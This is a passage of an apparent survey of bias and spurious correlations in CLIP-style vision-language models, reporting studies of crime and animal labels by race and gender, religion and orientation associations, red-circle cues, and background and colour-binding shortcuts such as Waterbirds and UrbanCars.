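| Middle Eastern | terrorist | 1.05 |
| Black | felon | 0.37 |
| White | psychopath | 0.32 |
| Latino | gang-related | 0.20 |

The largest association is with the group that had the largest excess of crime words in LAION-400M. Differences in training data can't fully explain OpenAI's figures, because its own model also associated "terrorist", which was not on OpenAI's list, most strongly with Middle Eastern men. Three crime labels can't represent everything a model associates with crime, and the associations seem to differ from word to word.

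### Members of Congress at two thresholds

OpenAI's other test dealt with labels that would each be acceptable alone. Agarwal and colleagues classified photographs of members of the US Congress, and CLIP identified every member's gender correctly. They then looked at every label whose probability exceeded a threshold, although they point out that CLIP wasn't designed to give several labels to one picture.

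With a list of 300 occupations and a threshold of 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A threshold of 0.5% is low, since 300 equally probable labels would each get 0.33%. But with CLIP's scale factor of 100, the eightfold difference between the thresholds corresponds to a difference of only $\ln(8)/100$, or about 0.02, in cosine similarity. A slightly different photograph or a shorter list could raise one of these labels above 4%.

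The second list consisted of labels that image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same photographs. With these labels, the difference was still visible at the higher threshold. CLIP attached words about hair and appearance, such as "brown hair" and "blonde", more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The only four occupations it attached more often to women were three terms for news presenters and "judge".

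Lowering the threshold from 4% to 0.5% partly narrowed the gap between the labels given to men and women. "Executive" and "military person", which had not appeared for women at 4%, appeared for both genders at 0.5%, and the labels most typical of men shifted to clothing such as "suit" and "tie". However, the words used for women's appearance remained uncommon for men. A developer who chose a threshold based only on label quality would therefore affect how differently the system describes men and women without noticing.

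Hamidieh and colleagues found similar associations in the open model. Among words for behaviour, "ambitious" was closest to men and "bossy" was closest to women. Their searches also showed patterns for combinations of race and gender that counting each separately would miss. More than half of the faces returned for "homemaker" were of Indian women, whereas "CEO" returned White men.

### Religion, nationality and sexual orientation

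Most early studies of CLIP covered only race and gender. Janghorbani and de Melo (2023), in *Multi-Modal Bias*, collected about 3,500 pictures from Flickr for 14 groups defined by religion, nationality, disability and sexual orientation. They searched for each group with 10 to 12 keywords, had people remove irrelevant pictures and kept 250 per group. They compared each group's pictures with 60 positive and 60 negative words.

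Of the 15 words that an OpenAI CLIP model matched most closely with the pictures for Islam, 11 were negative, and the top two were "impoverished" and "terrorist". For Judaism, 12 were negative, including "extremist". For Christianity, Buddhism and Hinduism, at least 12 of the 15 were positive. "Undocumented" was the closest word for Mexicans, and "offending", "vulgar" and "hateful" were among the closest for gay people. All 15 words for heterosexual people were positive. However, the scores within a list were close together. For Islam, "impoverished" scored 22.2 and "virtuous" scored 21.2.

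To measure the difference between two groups, Janghorbani and de Melo first give each picture $w$ a score for unpleasantness. With $A$ as the negative words and $B$ as the positive ones, the score is

$$\phi(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size $d$ is then the difference between the average scores of groups $X$ and $Y$, measured in standard deviations. Girrbach and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between women and men. $d$ is positive if the pictures of $X$ are, on average, closer to the negative words than those of $Y$. If the groups are the same size, $d$ can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only if all pictures within each group have the same score.

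| Group X | Group Y | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | Christian | 1.72 |
| Jewish | Christian | 1.69 |
| Gay | Heterosexual | 1.67 |
| Mental disability | No disability | 1.48 |
| Arab | American | 1.28 |
| Mexican | American | 1.13 |
| Chinese | American | 0.89 |
| Muslim | Jewish | 0.47 |

These effects are very large. At a value of 1.72, group membership accounts for about three quarters of the variation in the scores ($d^2/4$).

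Some of these associations may come from the settings of the photographs rather than the people in them. FairFace shows little except faces, while these pictures have whatever settings Flickr users photographed. If pictures found with keywords for heterosexuality tend to show weddings and those found with keywords for Islam tend to show poor neighbourhoods, CLIP could match both to words that suit the settings without linking those words to the groups. Janghorbani and de Melo acknowledge that the pictures contain many stereotypes and don't represent the groups. But they also tested the text encoder alone, using phrases instead of pictures, and got an effect size of 1.48 for Muslims and Christians, which the settings of the photographs can't explain.

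Similar tests on many more models suggest that such associations are common. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 such tests on 131 CLIP models. The results matched known human associations in 79% of cases, although some tests compared flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons rather than groups of people.

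Researchers can deal with misleading settings by using pictures that contradict a stereotype. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2022 with a dataset called VLStereoSet. As Janghorbani and de Melo describe it, the test measures how often a model picks a stereotypical statement as the caption for a picture that shows the opposite. If a picture shows a woman repairing an engine, for example, a model that picks a caption about a man is wrong. Researchers can therefore count errors as they do for a waterbird on land. The method doesn't work for labels such as "thief", which are never right for a portrait.

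### Animal labels from a standard list

OpenAI's researchers included four animals among their 21 labels to look for insults. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a study at Meta, instead used the 1,000 ImageNet labels and added only "people" and "face". Of ImageNet's many animal labels, the team counted 20 as harmful when applied to a person: 18 apes and monkeys, "pig" and "cockroach".

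The faces came from Casual Conversations, two sets of videos of paid or volunteer participants who stated their own age and gender. The larger analysis used 26,358 face crops from 5,567 people in seven countries. The team counted a result as harmful if at least three of the five labels most similar to the face were on the harmful list.

On average this happened for 72.9% of the faces with the darkest skin tone and 21.6% of those with the lightest. These rates are far higher than OpenAI's, but much of the gap comes from the label list and the scoring. Only two of the 1,002 labels directly describe a human face, so at least three of each face's top five labels had to be something else. The list has few other face-like objects, so apes and monkeys were likely candidates. The difference between skin tones is more informative than either rate because every face was scored against the same labels.

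The effects of gender and age are less clear because they varied between models. ViT-B/32, the CLIP model that processes images in the least detail, gave harmful labels to 57.5% of the women and 27.5% of the men. BLIP-2, a newer vision-language model that also learned to write captions, gave them to 33.6% of the women and 45.7% of the men. The effect of age was also reversed in BLIP-2, but the pattern for skin tone was the same in every model.

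Hazirbas and colleagues conclude that BLIP-2's disparity is more than twice as bad as CLIP's, even though BLIP-2 scores better on standard benchmarks. This conclusion depends on comparing the ratios of the rates rather than the differences. BLIP-2 gave harmful labels to 44.5% of the people with the darkest skin and 6.7% of those with the lightest, a ratio of almost 7, compared with about 3 for CLIP. BLIP-2's gap is 38 percentage points, which is smaller than the average gap of 51.

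Among the CLIP models the researchers compared, those with larger image encoders gave harmful labels higher probabilities, but did not produce them consistently more or less often. A system that shows only labels above a probability threshold would therefore show more of a larger model's harmful labels. BLIP-2 was less confident in its harmful labels than every CLIP model.

Poor lighting or an odd pose could cause some of these errors, but for 245 people, or 4.4% of the participants, the labels were harmful in all of their videos. Face masks sharply lowered the rate of harmful labels in all the models, which suggests that the models relied on the mouth and nose.

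### A red circle around a person

Cues that aren't part of a person can make CLIP more likely to give that person a crime label. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) found that drawing a red circle around part of a picture makes CLIP respond mainly to that part. This helps locate objects, and it worked better than cropping the picture. The researchers then tested whether the circle also changed how CLIP describes people.

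They used 1,000 synthetic faces and 1,352 crops of people from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The labels were neutral ("man", "woman", "person"), positive (the same words with "honest") or criminal ("criminal", "thief", "suspicious person"). The table shows the percentage of images with a criminal label:

| Image encoder | Synthetic faces, no circle | Synthetic faces, circle | Photographs, no circle | Photographs, circle |
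|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 63.9 | 80.9 | 29.8 | 47.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 57.9 | 67.5 | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.2 | 62.9 | 23.9 | 56.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 14.8 | 29.5 | 22.9 | 46.9 |
| RN50x16 | 52.9 | 47.7 | 43.0 | 46.9 |

In the four models with a transformer image encoder (ViT), the circle raised the share of criminal labels on photographs by 18 to 32 percentage points. Positive labels nearly disappeared, falling from 25.0% to 2.7% for the standard ViT-L/14. The circle had much less effect on the fifth model, a ResNet, and lowered its rate of criminal labels on synthetic faces. Without a circle, the rates also differed widely between models given the same faces and labels, from 14.8% to 63.9%.

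Shtedritski and colleagues suspect that CLIP learned the link from police footage and reports about missing people, in which editors circle a face. They could not check all of OpenAI's training data, but they searched six million pictures from one part of it. They found 70 pictures with hand-drawn markings among the 10,000 most likely candidates, or about 0.001% of the pictures searched. If CLIP learned to respond to red circles from pictures like these, a correlation can affect its labels even when it is extremely rare in the training data.

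When counting crime labels, the researchers compared red circles only with no circle, so the test can't show whether the colour, the shape or the act of marking someone matters most. But each face appears with and without the circle, which keeps age, race, clothing and lighting the same. This separates the effect of the circle from that of the person much better than a comparison between groups of people can. Qraitem and colleagues later added logos in a similar way to look for ones that trigger negative adjectives.

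### Results for newer models

In 2025 Al Sahili and colleagues used 10,954 FairFace portraits, roughly balanced across combinations of race and gender, to test OpenAI's models and open models trained on LAION data. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model gave crime labels to 13% of the portraits, close to what OpenAI had reported in 2021. The share given non-human labels rounded to 0%, compared with 4.9% in OpenAI's test of the same type of model. Since the model had not been retrained, the difference probably comes from the labels and the scoring. Low figures for newer models on this test therefore don't show that the problem with animal labels has gone away.

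The open ViT-L/14 model trained on LAION-400M gave crime labels to only 3% of the portraits. To compare groups, the team used a measure called max skew. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of groups $A$ and $B$ that get a crime label, it equals

$$S_{A,B}=\frac{\max(p_A,p_B)}{\min(p_A,p_B)}-1$$

OpenAI's model gave crime labels to one gender 1.23 times as often as to the other (a skew of 0.23), while the ratio for the open model was 3.18 (a skew of 2.18). But the open model used these labels much less often, so the gap between men and women was roughly three percentage points in both models.

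For race, the researchers average the skew over all pairs of groups, so a group with very few errors can dominate the average. Applied to OpenAI's 2021 table, the formula gives about 4.5, and three quarters of the total comes from the six pairs that include East Asian people, whose rate was 1.3%. A high racial skew can therefore arise mainly because one group gets very few crime labels, and it doesn't show which group gets the most. *Data Matters Most* reports a skew of 5.28 for the same type of model, and a skew that high often has the same cause when one rate is near zero.

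SigLIP 2, a newer encoder whose developers tried to reduce such biases, has improved only in some respects. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, compared it with three other multilingual models in ten languages. SigLIP 2 showed smaller differences between groups for words about competence and warmth, but kept the crime associations of English models and strengthened them in languages with few captions, such as Xhosa.

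In the same paper, Al Sahili and colleagues state that every multilingual model has a stronger gender skew than its English counterpart, but the figures in an earlier version don't fully support this. NLLB-CLIP joins OpenAI's image encoder to the text encoder of a translation model. On FairFace, it had a gender skew of 0.07 for crime in English, compared with 1.19 for the English model with the same image encoder. NLLB-CLIP's racial skew for crime ranged from 0.13 in Spanish to 17.27 in Finnish. Some of the variation between languages may come from the translations of the test phrases, because a language model produced them and the team checked only a few.

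Newer systems also use image encoders to find things in a picture. SteerViT adds trained layers to an existing image encoder so that a text prompt determines which part of the picture it focuses on, and returns a heat map of the matching region. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tested SteerViT on grids of four people who were identical except for perceived race, using prompts that gave no basis for choosing one person over another. SteerViT selected the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for crime words than for occupation words, with a wide confidence interval from 1.1 to 17.2. It selected the Black person 12.8 points more often for "the monkey" than for "the dog". When all four people were women, it selected the Black woman 75.6% of the time for "the man" and 38.4% of the time for "the person".

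These figures are for the worst of seven versions, which was built on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. The version built on SigLIP 2 had a crime effect of 4.3 points. On real photographs of several people, the main version's crime effect was 2.6 points, so the effect in practice may be smaller than on the grids of matched faces.

Azizi and colleagues traced most of the effect to the last two of the six added layers. The words "criminal" and "thief" never appear in the captions that trained those layers, so counting crime words in captions would not have revealed this association in advance. The text encoder also did not place crime words closer to "Black" than it placed occupation words. The effect is avoidable, since four other systems that locate things from text, including CLIPSeg, which is built on CLIP, showed essentially no crime effect on the same pictures.

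### Labels that users write themselves

OpenAI's 4.9% figure comes from a test that deliberately offered labels such as "thief" and "gorilla" for faces, so it doesn't measure how often users of CLIP-based products see an animal label. Sensible developers would probably not offer such labels, and a photo app with only harmless labels will never return them.

But users, rather than OpenAI, choose the labels. Agarwal and colleagues note that "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result". They also expect CLIP to enable specialised uses that have no ready-made model, and warn that some of these involve surveillance. A shop owner could search camera footage for a "suspicious person" with no training data and little technical skill, and CLIP would rank the customers even if none of them had done anything suspicious.

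Labels can be harmful even if nobody wrote them as insults. The ape and monkey labels in Meta's study came from ImageNet, one of the most widely used lists in image recognition, and the hair and clothing labels for members of Congress came from commercial services. Developers can remove labels they expect to be harmful, but the "child" example shows that leaving a label out can also cause harm.

A system could instead refuse requests that a picture can't answer. SteerViT can't, because its heat map always adds up to 100%, just as CLIP's probabilities do. Azizi and colleagues tested whether the heat map looks different when the request is for something visible, such as a police officer in uniform, than when it is for an absent pizza or "the criminal". The map separated the two kinds of request no better than chance. In other systems, low confidence was a useful sign that an object was missing,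 but it worked much less well for "the criminal", because the system can match the word to someone in the picture. Two newer models, SAM 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, refused requests like "the criminal", but they also refused requests for occupations that were plainly visible.

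## Recognising things by the people and objects beside them

CLIP can also misidentify an object because of who or what appears with it. For example, it recognises a baby's pacifier much less reliably when there is no baby in the picture. Objects have correct labels, so researchers can measure this effect by comparing CLIP's accuracy on pictures with and without a particular person or thing.

### Objects in pictures of women and men

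In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups* (2023), Hall, Gustafson and colleagues tested whether models recognise objects equally well beside men and beside women. They used Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 photographs in which annotators had boxed and named things. The team inferred gender from labels such as "wife" and "groom". They kept only pictures whose labels indicated a single gender, and objects that appeared in at least 50 pictures of each gender. This left 25,215 pictures and 408 kinds of object.

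The team tested OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 and two models that build on CLIP. Detic draws boxes around objects, and LSeg assigns a label to every pixel. To compare the three, the researchers checked only whether each model found an object somewhere in the picture.

Since one photograph can contain many objects, there is no single right label to choose. The researchers therefore used average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures for a given object. Suppose $P$ pictures contain a necktie, and the model's ranking for "necktie" puts them in positions $r_1<r_2<\dots<r_P$. Then

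$$AP=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

If two pictures contain a necktie and the model ranks them first and third, the average precision is $(1/1+2/3)/2$, or about 83%. It is 100% if every picture with a necktie ranks above every picture without one. For each object, the gender gap is the average precision among pictures of men minus the average precision among pictures of women.

All three models recognised many objects better in pictures of one gender than the other, and it was often the same gender for all three. The gap was among the largest for neckties, which the models recognised better in pictures of men. Averaging over all objects hid most of these differences, because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out.

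The team repeated the test on 1,412 pictures from COCO. Twenty objects for CLIP and 15 for Detic had gaps of more than five percentage points in the same direction in both collections, which makes it less likely that the gaps came from peculiarities of Visual Genome. However, five points was the team's own cut-off for a difference that matters in practice, not a test of statistical significance.

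Hall and colleagues also compared the gaps with associations in word2vec, a set of word vectors trained on news articles. The names of many objects that the models recognised better beside men were also closer to words for men in word2vec, and the same was true for women. They concluded that language can contribute to the gaps. But men wear most neckties in photographs as well as in news stories, so a model could learn to link neckties with men from either.

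### How the measurement changes the gap

A gap in average precision can appear even when the model makes errors at the same rate for men and women. Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* by repeating the test of CLIP ViT-B/32 with different methods.

One problem is that precision depends on how common an object is. Let $\alpha$ be the share of pictures that contain the object. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of those pictures in which the model finds it, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of the other pictures in which the model wrongly reports it. Precision, the share of the model's reports that are correct, is then

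$$\text{precision}=\frac{\alpha\,\text{TPR}}{\alpha\,\text{TPR}+(1-\alpha)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a model finds 80% of umbrellas and wrongly reports an umbrella in 10% of the pictures without one, whether the pictures show women or men. If 20% of the pictures of women and 5% of the pictures of men contain an umbrella, its precision is 67% for women and 30% for men, entirely because umbrellas are more common in the pictures of women.

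To remove this effect, the researchers drew separate samples for men and women, each with one picture containing the object for every five without it. In the example, precision would then be 62% for both. In the real data, CLIP had seemed to recognise umbrellas, dresses and hair better in pictures of women, but these gaps shrank or disappeared in the new samples. For earrings and helmets, the gap reversed. Averaged over all objects, the original method showed no significant difference between men and women, but with equal ratios CLIP did better for men. This held in both Visual Genome and COCO.

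True and false positive rates don't depend on how common an object is, but they require a similarity threshold above which an object counts as present, and CLIP has no natural one. Suppose handbags in pictures of women have a similarity of 0.25 to "handbag", and those in pictures of men 0.23. A threshold of 0.24 would find all of the women's handbags and none of the men's, while 0.22 would find them all. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each object, using a fifth of the data. The thresholds moved when they changed which pictures they included, which may explain why some gaps appeared or vanished. The gap in false positives for "wristlet", for instance, was statistically significant with some selections of pictures and not with others.

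The selection matters because the gender labels are unreliable for some pictures. Many of the boxes around people are very small, so the annotators may have guessed the person's gender. Annotators also often called pairs of animals "mother" and "child", which put pictures of animals in the women's group. After the team removed such terms, the gap for "bear" shrank.

Annotators can also apply object labels differently in pictures of women and men. They labelled hair ties as neckties much more often in pictures of women, and Hall and colleagues found that halter swimsuits, which tie behind the neck, were also labelled as neckties. A model that recognises neckties correctly would score worse on those pictures. Annotators also sometimes seem to have relied on gender when labelling dresses and handbags. For example, they labelled a garment on a woman as a dress when the picture didn't show enough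 to tell it from a shirt.

Some large gaps remained after all these corrections, but they don't prove that CLIP uses gender as a cue. Suits and ties may appear together more often in pictures of men, so CLIP could recognise a tie by the suit instead of by the man. Equalising how often ties appear doesn't correct for this. A better test would show the same tie on a man and on a woman in otherwise identical pictures, much as Shtedritski and colleagues compared the same faces with and without a red circle. Hall and colleagues recommend using the gaps to find errors that deserve a closer look, but don't consider such measurements enough to certify that a model is fair.

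### Hair colour in CelebA

The hair-colour test in CelebA, in which gender is the cue, avoids some of these problems because almost every picture is a portrait and the question is always whether the person is blond. Researchers divide the pictures into four groups by hair colour and gender. Blond men are the smallest group and usually the one models recognise worst.

An ordinary classifier trained on CelebA learns the link between gender and hair colour from the dataset's pictures. A zero-shot test uses CLIP without training it on these pictures, so any such link it makes must come from its web data. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP's accuracy didn't drop for blond men, so they left CelebA out of their experiments. They took this result as a sign that contrastive models don't necessarily learn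 the same spurious correlations as ordinary classifiers.

Newer measurements show that CLIP still makes many errors on this test. Sarridis and colleagues compared each portrait with phrases such as "a photo of a person with platinum blonde hair" and "a photo of a person with auburn hair", none of which mention gender. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 models correctly classified 72.2% and 75.8% of portraits in their worst groups. Random guessing would get 50%, and the classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA got 41.1%.

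These results don't necessarily contradict Yang and colleagues, who studied other versions of CLIP. A model with a worst-group score of 72% could be less accurate for blond men in particular, or it could often confuse blond and brown hair in everyone. We would also need the accuracy for blond women to know which. The evidence that OpenAI's models use gender to judge hair colour is therefore weaker than it appears from the worst-group scores alone.

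### Two cues at once in UrbanCars

Most photographs contain more than one cue that a model could use. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) to test what happens when a background and an object both point to the wrong answer. They cut cars out of photographs, placed each in the centre of a new background and added another object on the right. The model has to decide whether the car is an urban or a country type.

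| Part of the picture | Urban | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Car | sedan, hatchback, sports car | pickup truck, van, SUV |
| Background | alley, crosswalk, petrol station | forest road, field road, desert road |
| Object | fire hydrant, stop sign, traffic light | cow, horse, sheep |

The training set has 4,000 pictures of each type of car. The background matches the car in 95% of them, and the object matches the car in 95%, independently of the background. Both therefore match in $0.95^2=90.25\%$ of the pictures, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%, which is 10 pictures for each type of car. In the test set, all eight combinations of car, background and object are equally common.

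Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, on these pictures. The table shows its accuracy, calculated from the drops they report:

| Test pictures | Accuracy (%) | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed as in training | 97.6 | |
| Only the background conflicts | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Only the object conflicts | 86.4 | 11.2 |
| Both conflict | 28.4 | 69.2 |

The drop with two conflicting cues is more than twice the sum of the other two drops. A simple calculation shows why. In the training set, an urban background makes an urban car $0.95/0.05=19$ times as likely as a country car, and an urban object does the same. Let $L$ be how many times likelier the car's own appearance makes the correct type than the wrong one. An ideal classifier that combined all three would then favour the correct type by odds of

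$$L\times 19^{\,b}\times 19^{\,o}$$

where $b$ is 1 if the background matches the car and −1 if it conflicts, and $o$ is the same for the object. If only one of them conflicts, the two factors cancel and the car decides. If both conflict, the classifier is right only if $L$ is greater than $19^2=361$. A pickup truck must then look more than 361 times as likely to be a country car as an urban one. With a single cue of the same strength, as in CelebA or Waterbirds, 19 would be enough.

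A real network doesn't calculate these odds exactly, and Li and colleagues found that it learned the two cues at different times. After one pass through the training data, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of the balanced validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, they matched each in just over 70%. Training a model to ignore one cue can also make it rely more on the other, which is the problem the paper's title refers to.

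CLIP's zero-shot results on UrbanCars have to come from links it learned from web data, for example between pickup trucks and farmland. Sarridis and colleagues used phrases such as "a photo of a sedan car" and "a photo of a pickup car" rather than the labels "urban" and "country", which would match the backgrounds directly. On each model's worst group, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 classified 51.2% of images correctly and ViT-B/32 only 29.6%. Both scores are far below the same models' results on CelebA, and the second is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

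The number of cues is probably not the only reason for this difference. UrbanCars pictures are collages that look unlike most web photographs, while CelebA's are ordinary portraits. The lowest of eight scores also tends to be lower than the lowest of four, even if the scores differ only by chance. The country cars include vans and minivans, but their phrases mention only trucks, jeeps and pickups, so CLIP might match a minivan to "compact car" on any background. The list of country cars also includes an Aston Martin convertible, probably by mistake. The ResNet-50 results are better evidence that two cues are harder than one, because they compare the same kinds of cars and pictures.

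### Cues for everyday objects in ImageNet

The builders of UrbanCars chose the cues in advance. Yang and colleagues instead searched for cues that CLIP already used when it classified ImageNet pictures. They ran a detection program on the pictures of each class to find other things in them, such as hands or babies. For each thing $s$ they then calculated the difference in CLIP's accuracy between the pictures with it and those without it:

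$$\delta(s)=\text{acc}(s\text{ present})-\text{acc}(s\text{ absent})$$

A large difference doesn't always indicate a fault. CLIP might recognise yellow taxis better than others, but yellow is a reasonable sign of a taxi in many cities. The researchers therefore looked through the largest differences and judged which cues were spurious. These are their examples for OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder:

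| Cue | Object | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | Most common wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | baby pacifier | 62.1 | water bottle |
| Can | can opener | 45.2 | letter opener |
| Hand | eraser | 18.5 | pencil case |
| Ring | whistle | 15.2 | padlock |
| Pencil | pencil sharpener | 8.4 | pencil case |

These figures come from ImageNet's training pictures, because the validation set has only 50 per class. The paper's text gives 69.1 points for the pacifier instead of 62.1. In the validation set, CLIP recognised all the pacifiers in pictures with a baby and 30.8% of those in pictures without one. If an online shop photographs pacifiers on a white background, CLIP could therefore label many of them as water bottles.

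Like the gender gaps, these differences come from comparing different photographs. A pacifier without a baby may also be smaller in the picture, in its packaging or at an unusual angle. Yang and colleagues supported their interpretation with heat maps of the regions that most influenced CLIP's answer, which for pacifiers highlighted the baby's face. The large gap and the heat maps together make it likely that CLIP relies on the baby, though a stronger test would remove only the baby from the picture.

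Three of the five labels also contain the name of the cue: "baby pacifier", "can opener" and "pencil sharpener". A picture of a can is probably similar to the text "can opener" partly because of the word "can", whether or not cans and can openers often appear together on the web. The shared word may have contributed to the two largest differences, but it can't explain the effect of the hand beside the eraser. An easy check would be to use "pacifier" alone as the label.

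### When CLIP calls a lemon purple

CLIP can also mix up the properties of two objects that it recognises well on their own. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) showed CLIP a picture of a lemon beside an eggplant and asked for the colour of each. It chose "purple" for the lemon and "yellow" for the eggplant.

For a larger test, the researchers took pictures of 13 kinds of fruit and vegetable on white backgrounds and placed two different kinds side by side to make 494 pictures. CLIP had to complete the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" (or the same for another item) with one of five colours. With one object in the picture, it was almost always right. With two, it was right less often than the 20% expected from random guessing, and about 80% of the time it gave the other object's colour.

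Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. They suggest that CLIP treats a picture as a "bag of concepts", here a lemon, an eggplant, yellow and purple, with no record of which colour belongs to which object. That alone would make CLIP choose between yellow and purple at random. On this account, it prefers purple because the word "lemon" already covers the lemon and its usual colour, while "purple" also covers the eggplant, so "purple lemon" describes more of the picture than "yellow lemon".

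If this is right, the preference should disappear when the objects have unusual colours. The researchers used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of items such as red lemons and green eggplants. The word "lemon" doesn't account for red, so red and green should now be equally good additions. CLIP did choose between the two colours almost at random. It named the colour correctly in about 80% of pictures with a single object, so it could recognise the unusual colours and failed only to connect them with the right objects.

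This differs from a shortcut such as using a baby to recognise a pacifier, which links one cue to one label because the two often appear together. Here, CLIP has correctly learned that eggplants are purple and applies that colour to the lemon. It doesn't need to have learned that lemons are purple, which they hardly ever are. The wrong answer changes with the picture, so CLIP would tend to call the same lemon "red" beside a tomato. Counting how often "lemon" and "purple" appear together in the training captions would not reveal the problem, and removing the few purple lemons from the data would not solve it.

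The two problems can still cause the same error. If a picture shows a can and a can opener, CLIP may favour the label "can opener" both because the objects often appear together and because the label covers both.

Yamada and colleagues found a pattern for parts of objects similar to the one for colours, using 356 computer-generated scenes and eight pairs such as plants and leaves, cars and wheels, and people and clothes. They also tested CLIP on colour questions about ordinary photographs from VQA-v2, a standard question set. In one photograph of a banana with black-and-white portraits, CLIP labelled the banana black. The researchers examined 100 of its mistakes and attributed about half to concept association bias. That figure depends on their judgement, since a wrong colour can have other causes, such as poor lighting.

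Such errors could matter in pictures of several people, where a model may need to tell who is wearing or holding something. Hall and colleagues removed pictures with labels for both men and women, so their results don't show how often CLIP assigns an object to the wrong person.

To compare models, Yamada and colleagues defined a score from two percentages: $A$, how often a model names the colour of the right object, and $A^*$, how often it names the colour of the other one:

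$$\text{score}=\frac{A^*-A+1}{2}$$

The score is 1 if the model always names the other object's colour, 0 if it never makes a mistake, and 0.5 if it names both colours equally often. Models like CLIP, which compare an image with a finished text, scored higher than models that write an answer word by word. BLIP and BLIP-2 can do both, and they scored lower when they wrote captions, but they still gave the other object's colour 47% and 48% of the time. OFA, which was trained only by generating its output step by step, showed almost no bias.

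This suggests that contrastive training contributes to the problem, but OFA differs from CLIP in other ways, including its architecture. Because CLIP encodes the image and the text separately, the word "lemon" can't direct the image encoder to the lemon. BLIP and BLIP-2 each have a version that processes image and text together before deciding whether they match, and it had a lower score than the contrastive version. Yamada and colleagues then added a layer to CLIP that processes both together and trained it on questions about images. This reduced the bias, and the versions with less bias answered more questions correctly. They caution that it may not solve the general problem of connecting properties with the right objects.

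## Backgrounds as cues for animals

To test whether a model recognises birds by the scenery behind them, researchers most often use Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting cut-out birds onto scenes of land or water. According to *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations* (Dai and Joshi, 2024), the birds come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and the scenes from Places, a collection of photographs of different settings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues count 11,788 pictures: 6,220 of landbirds on land, 2,905 of landbirds on water, 1,832 of waterbirds on water and 831 of waterbirds on land.

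### One result for CLIP on Waterbirds

Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds without training it on any of the pictures. The table shows its accuracy in the four groups:

| Bird | On water (%) | On land (%) | Drop on the conflicting background (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3 | 70.1 | 18.2 |
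| Landbird | 90.5 | 99.1 | 8.6 |

The unweighted mean of the four accuracies is 87.0%, and worst-group accuracy is 70.1%. Weighting each group by its share of the whole dataset would raise the average to 93.3%, because waterbirds on land make up only 7% of the pictures.

By the same figures, the kind of bird affected CLIP's answers several times as much as the background did. Assuming every wrong answer named the other kind of bird, CLIP answered "waterbird" for 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land, and for 9.5% of landbirds on water and 0.9% of those on land. Changing the background from land to water therefore raised the share of "waterbird" answers by 18.2 percentage points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds. Changing the bird from a landbird to a waterbird raised it by 78.8 points on water and 69.2 on land.

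### Why other Waterbirds results differ

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports that CLIP recognised 92.0% of waterbirds on water but 50.7% of those on land, and 94.8% of landbirds on land but 53.4% of those on water. By the same calculation, the background influenced the answers almost as much as the bird did (41 points compared with 45). Reported worst-group accuracy ranges from about 36% in Dai and Joshi's work to 83.6% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025).

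Part of this variation probably comes from the texts. Dai and Joshi used "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", and the words "land" and "water" in these labels may match the scenery directly. Ranasinghe and colleagues instead used the names of species, such as "Laysan Albatross" and "Painted Bunting". Unusually, they also compared the texts with each region of a picture separately and ignored regions that best matched "background". This should reduce the influence of the scenery, but their results still varied substantially with the choice of texts.

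Training also affects accuracy. With the same species names, a CLIP model that Ranasinghe and colleagues trained on 12 million image-caption pairs recognised 48.1% of waterbirds on land and 38.8% of landbirds on water. A worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, such as the 70.1% for CLIP, therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, texts and scoring.

### Erasing the scenery

Dai and Joshi tested the influence of the background more directly. They used the dataset's outline of each bird to erase everything else, then repeated the test. Accuracy rose in both conflicting groups, changed little for landbirds on land, and fell for waterbirds on water in all three CLIP models. CLIP had therefore used the water to recognise some of the waterbirds.

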